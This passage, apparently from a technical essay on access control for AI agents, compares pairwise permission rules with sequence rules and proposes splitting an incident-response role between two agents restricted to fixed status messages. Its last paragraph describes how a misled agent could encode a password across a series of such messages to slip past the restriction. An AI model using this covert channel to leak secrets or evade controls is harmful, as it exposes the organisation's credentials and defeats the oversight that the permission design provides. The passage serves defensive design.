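| The agent reads settings, lets that token expire, then posts | Allowed | Refused |
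| One agent reads settings and tells another, which posts | Allowed if the agents use separate sessions | Allowed unless the software combines their histories |

A rule about which rights an agent may hold together is easier to review than a rule about the order in which it uses them. The company's seven rights form 21 pairs, and an administrator can check them all before deployment. If order matters, there are 49 pairs, counting a right followed by itself, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. A sequence rule also needs a reliable record of what the agent has done. If the software crashes and loses the record that the agent read the settings, the rule no longer stops it from posting.

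A sequence rule against posting after reading would also disrupt the on-call company's normal work, because its agents usually need to investigate before they announce anything. The company could allow the post if a person approves the wording, just as the final step in the release example is allowed after a review.

The company could also split `respond` between two agents, one with `diagnose` and `service.restart` and the other with only `status.post`. If the first agent could send free text to the second, it could include the password, so the company should limit its messages to the name of a service and one of, say, four fixed statuses. With 20 services, that allows only 80 possible messages. A misled agent could still encode a password in a series of these messages, but a random 12-character password would take about 13 of them, and a limit on notices per hour would make that slow and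 conspicuous.
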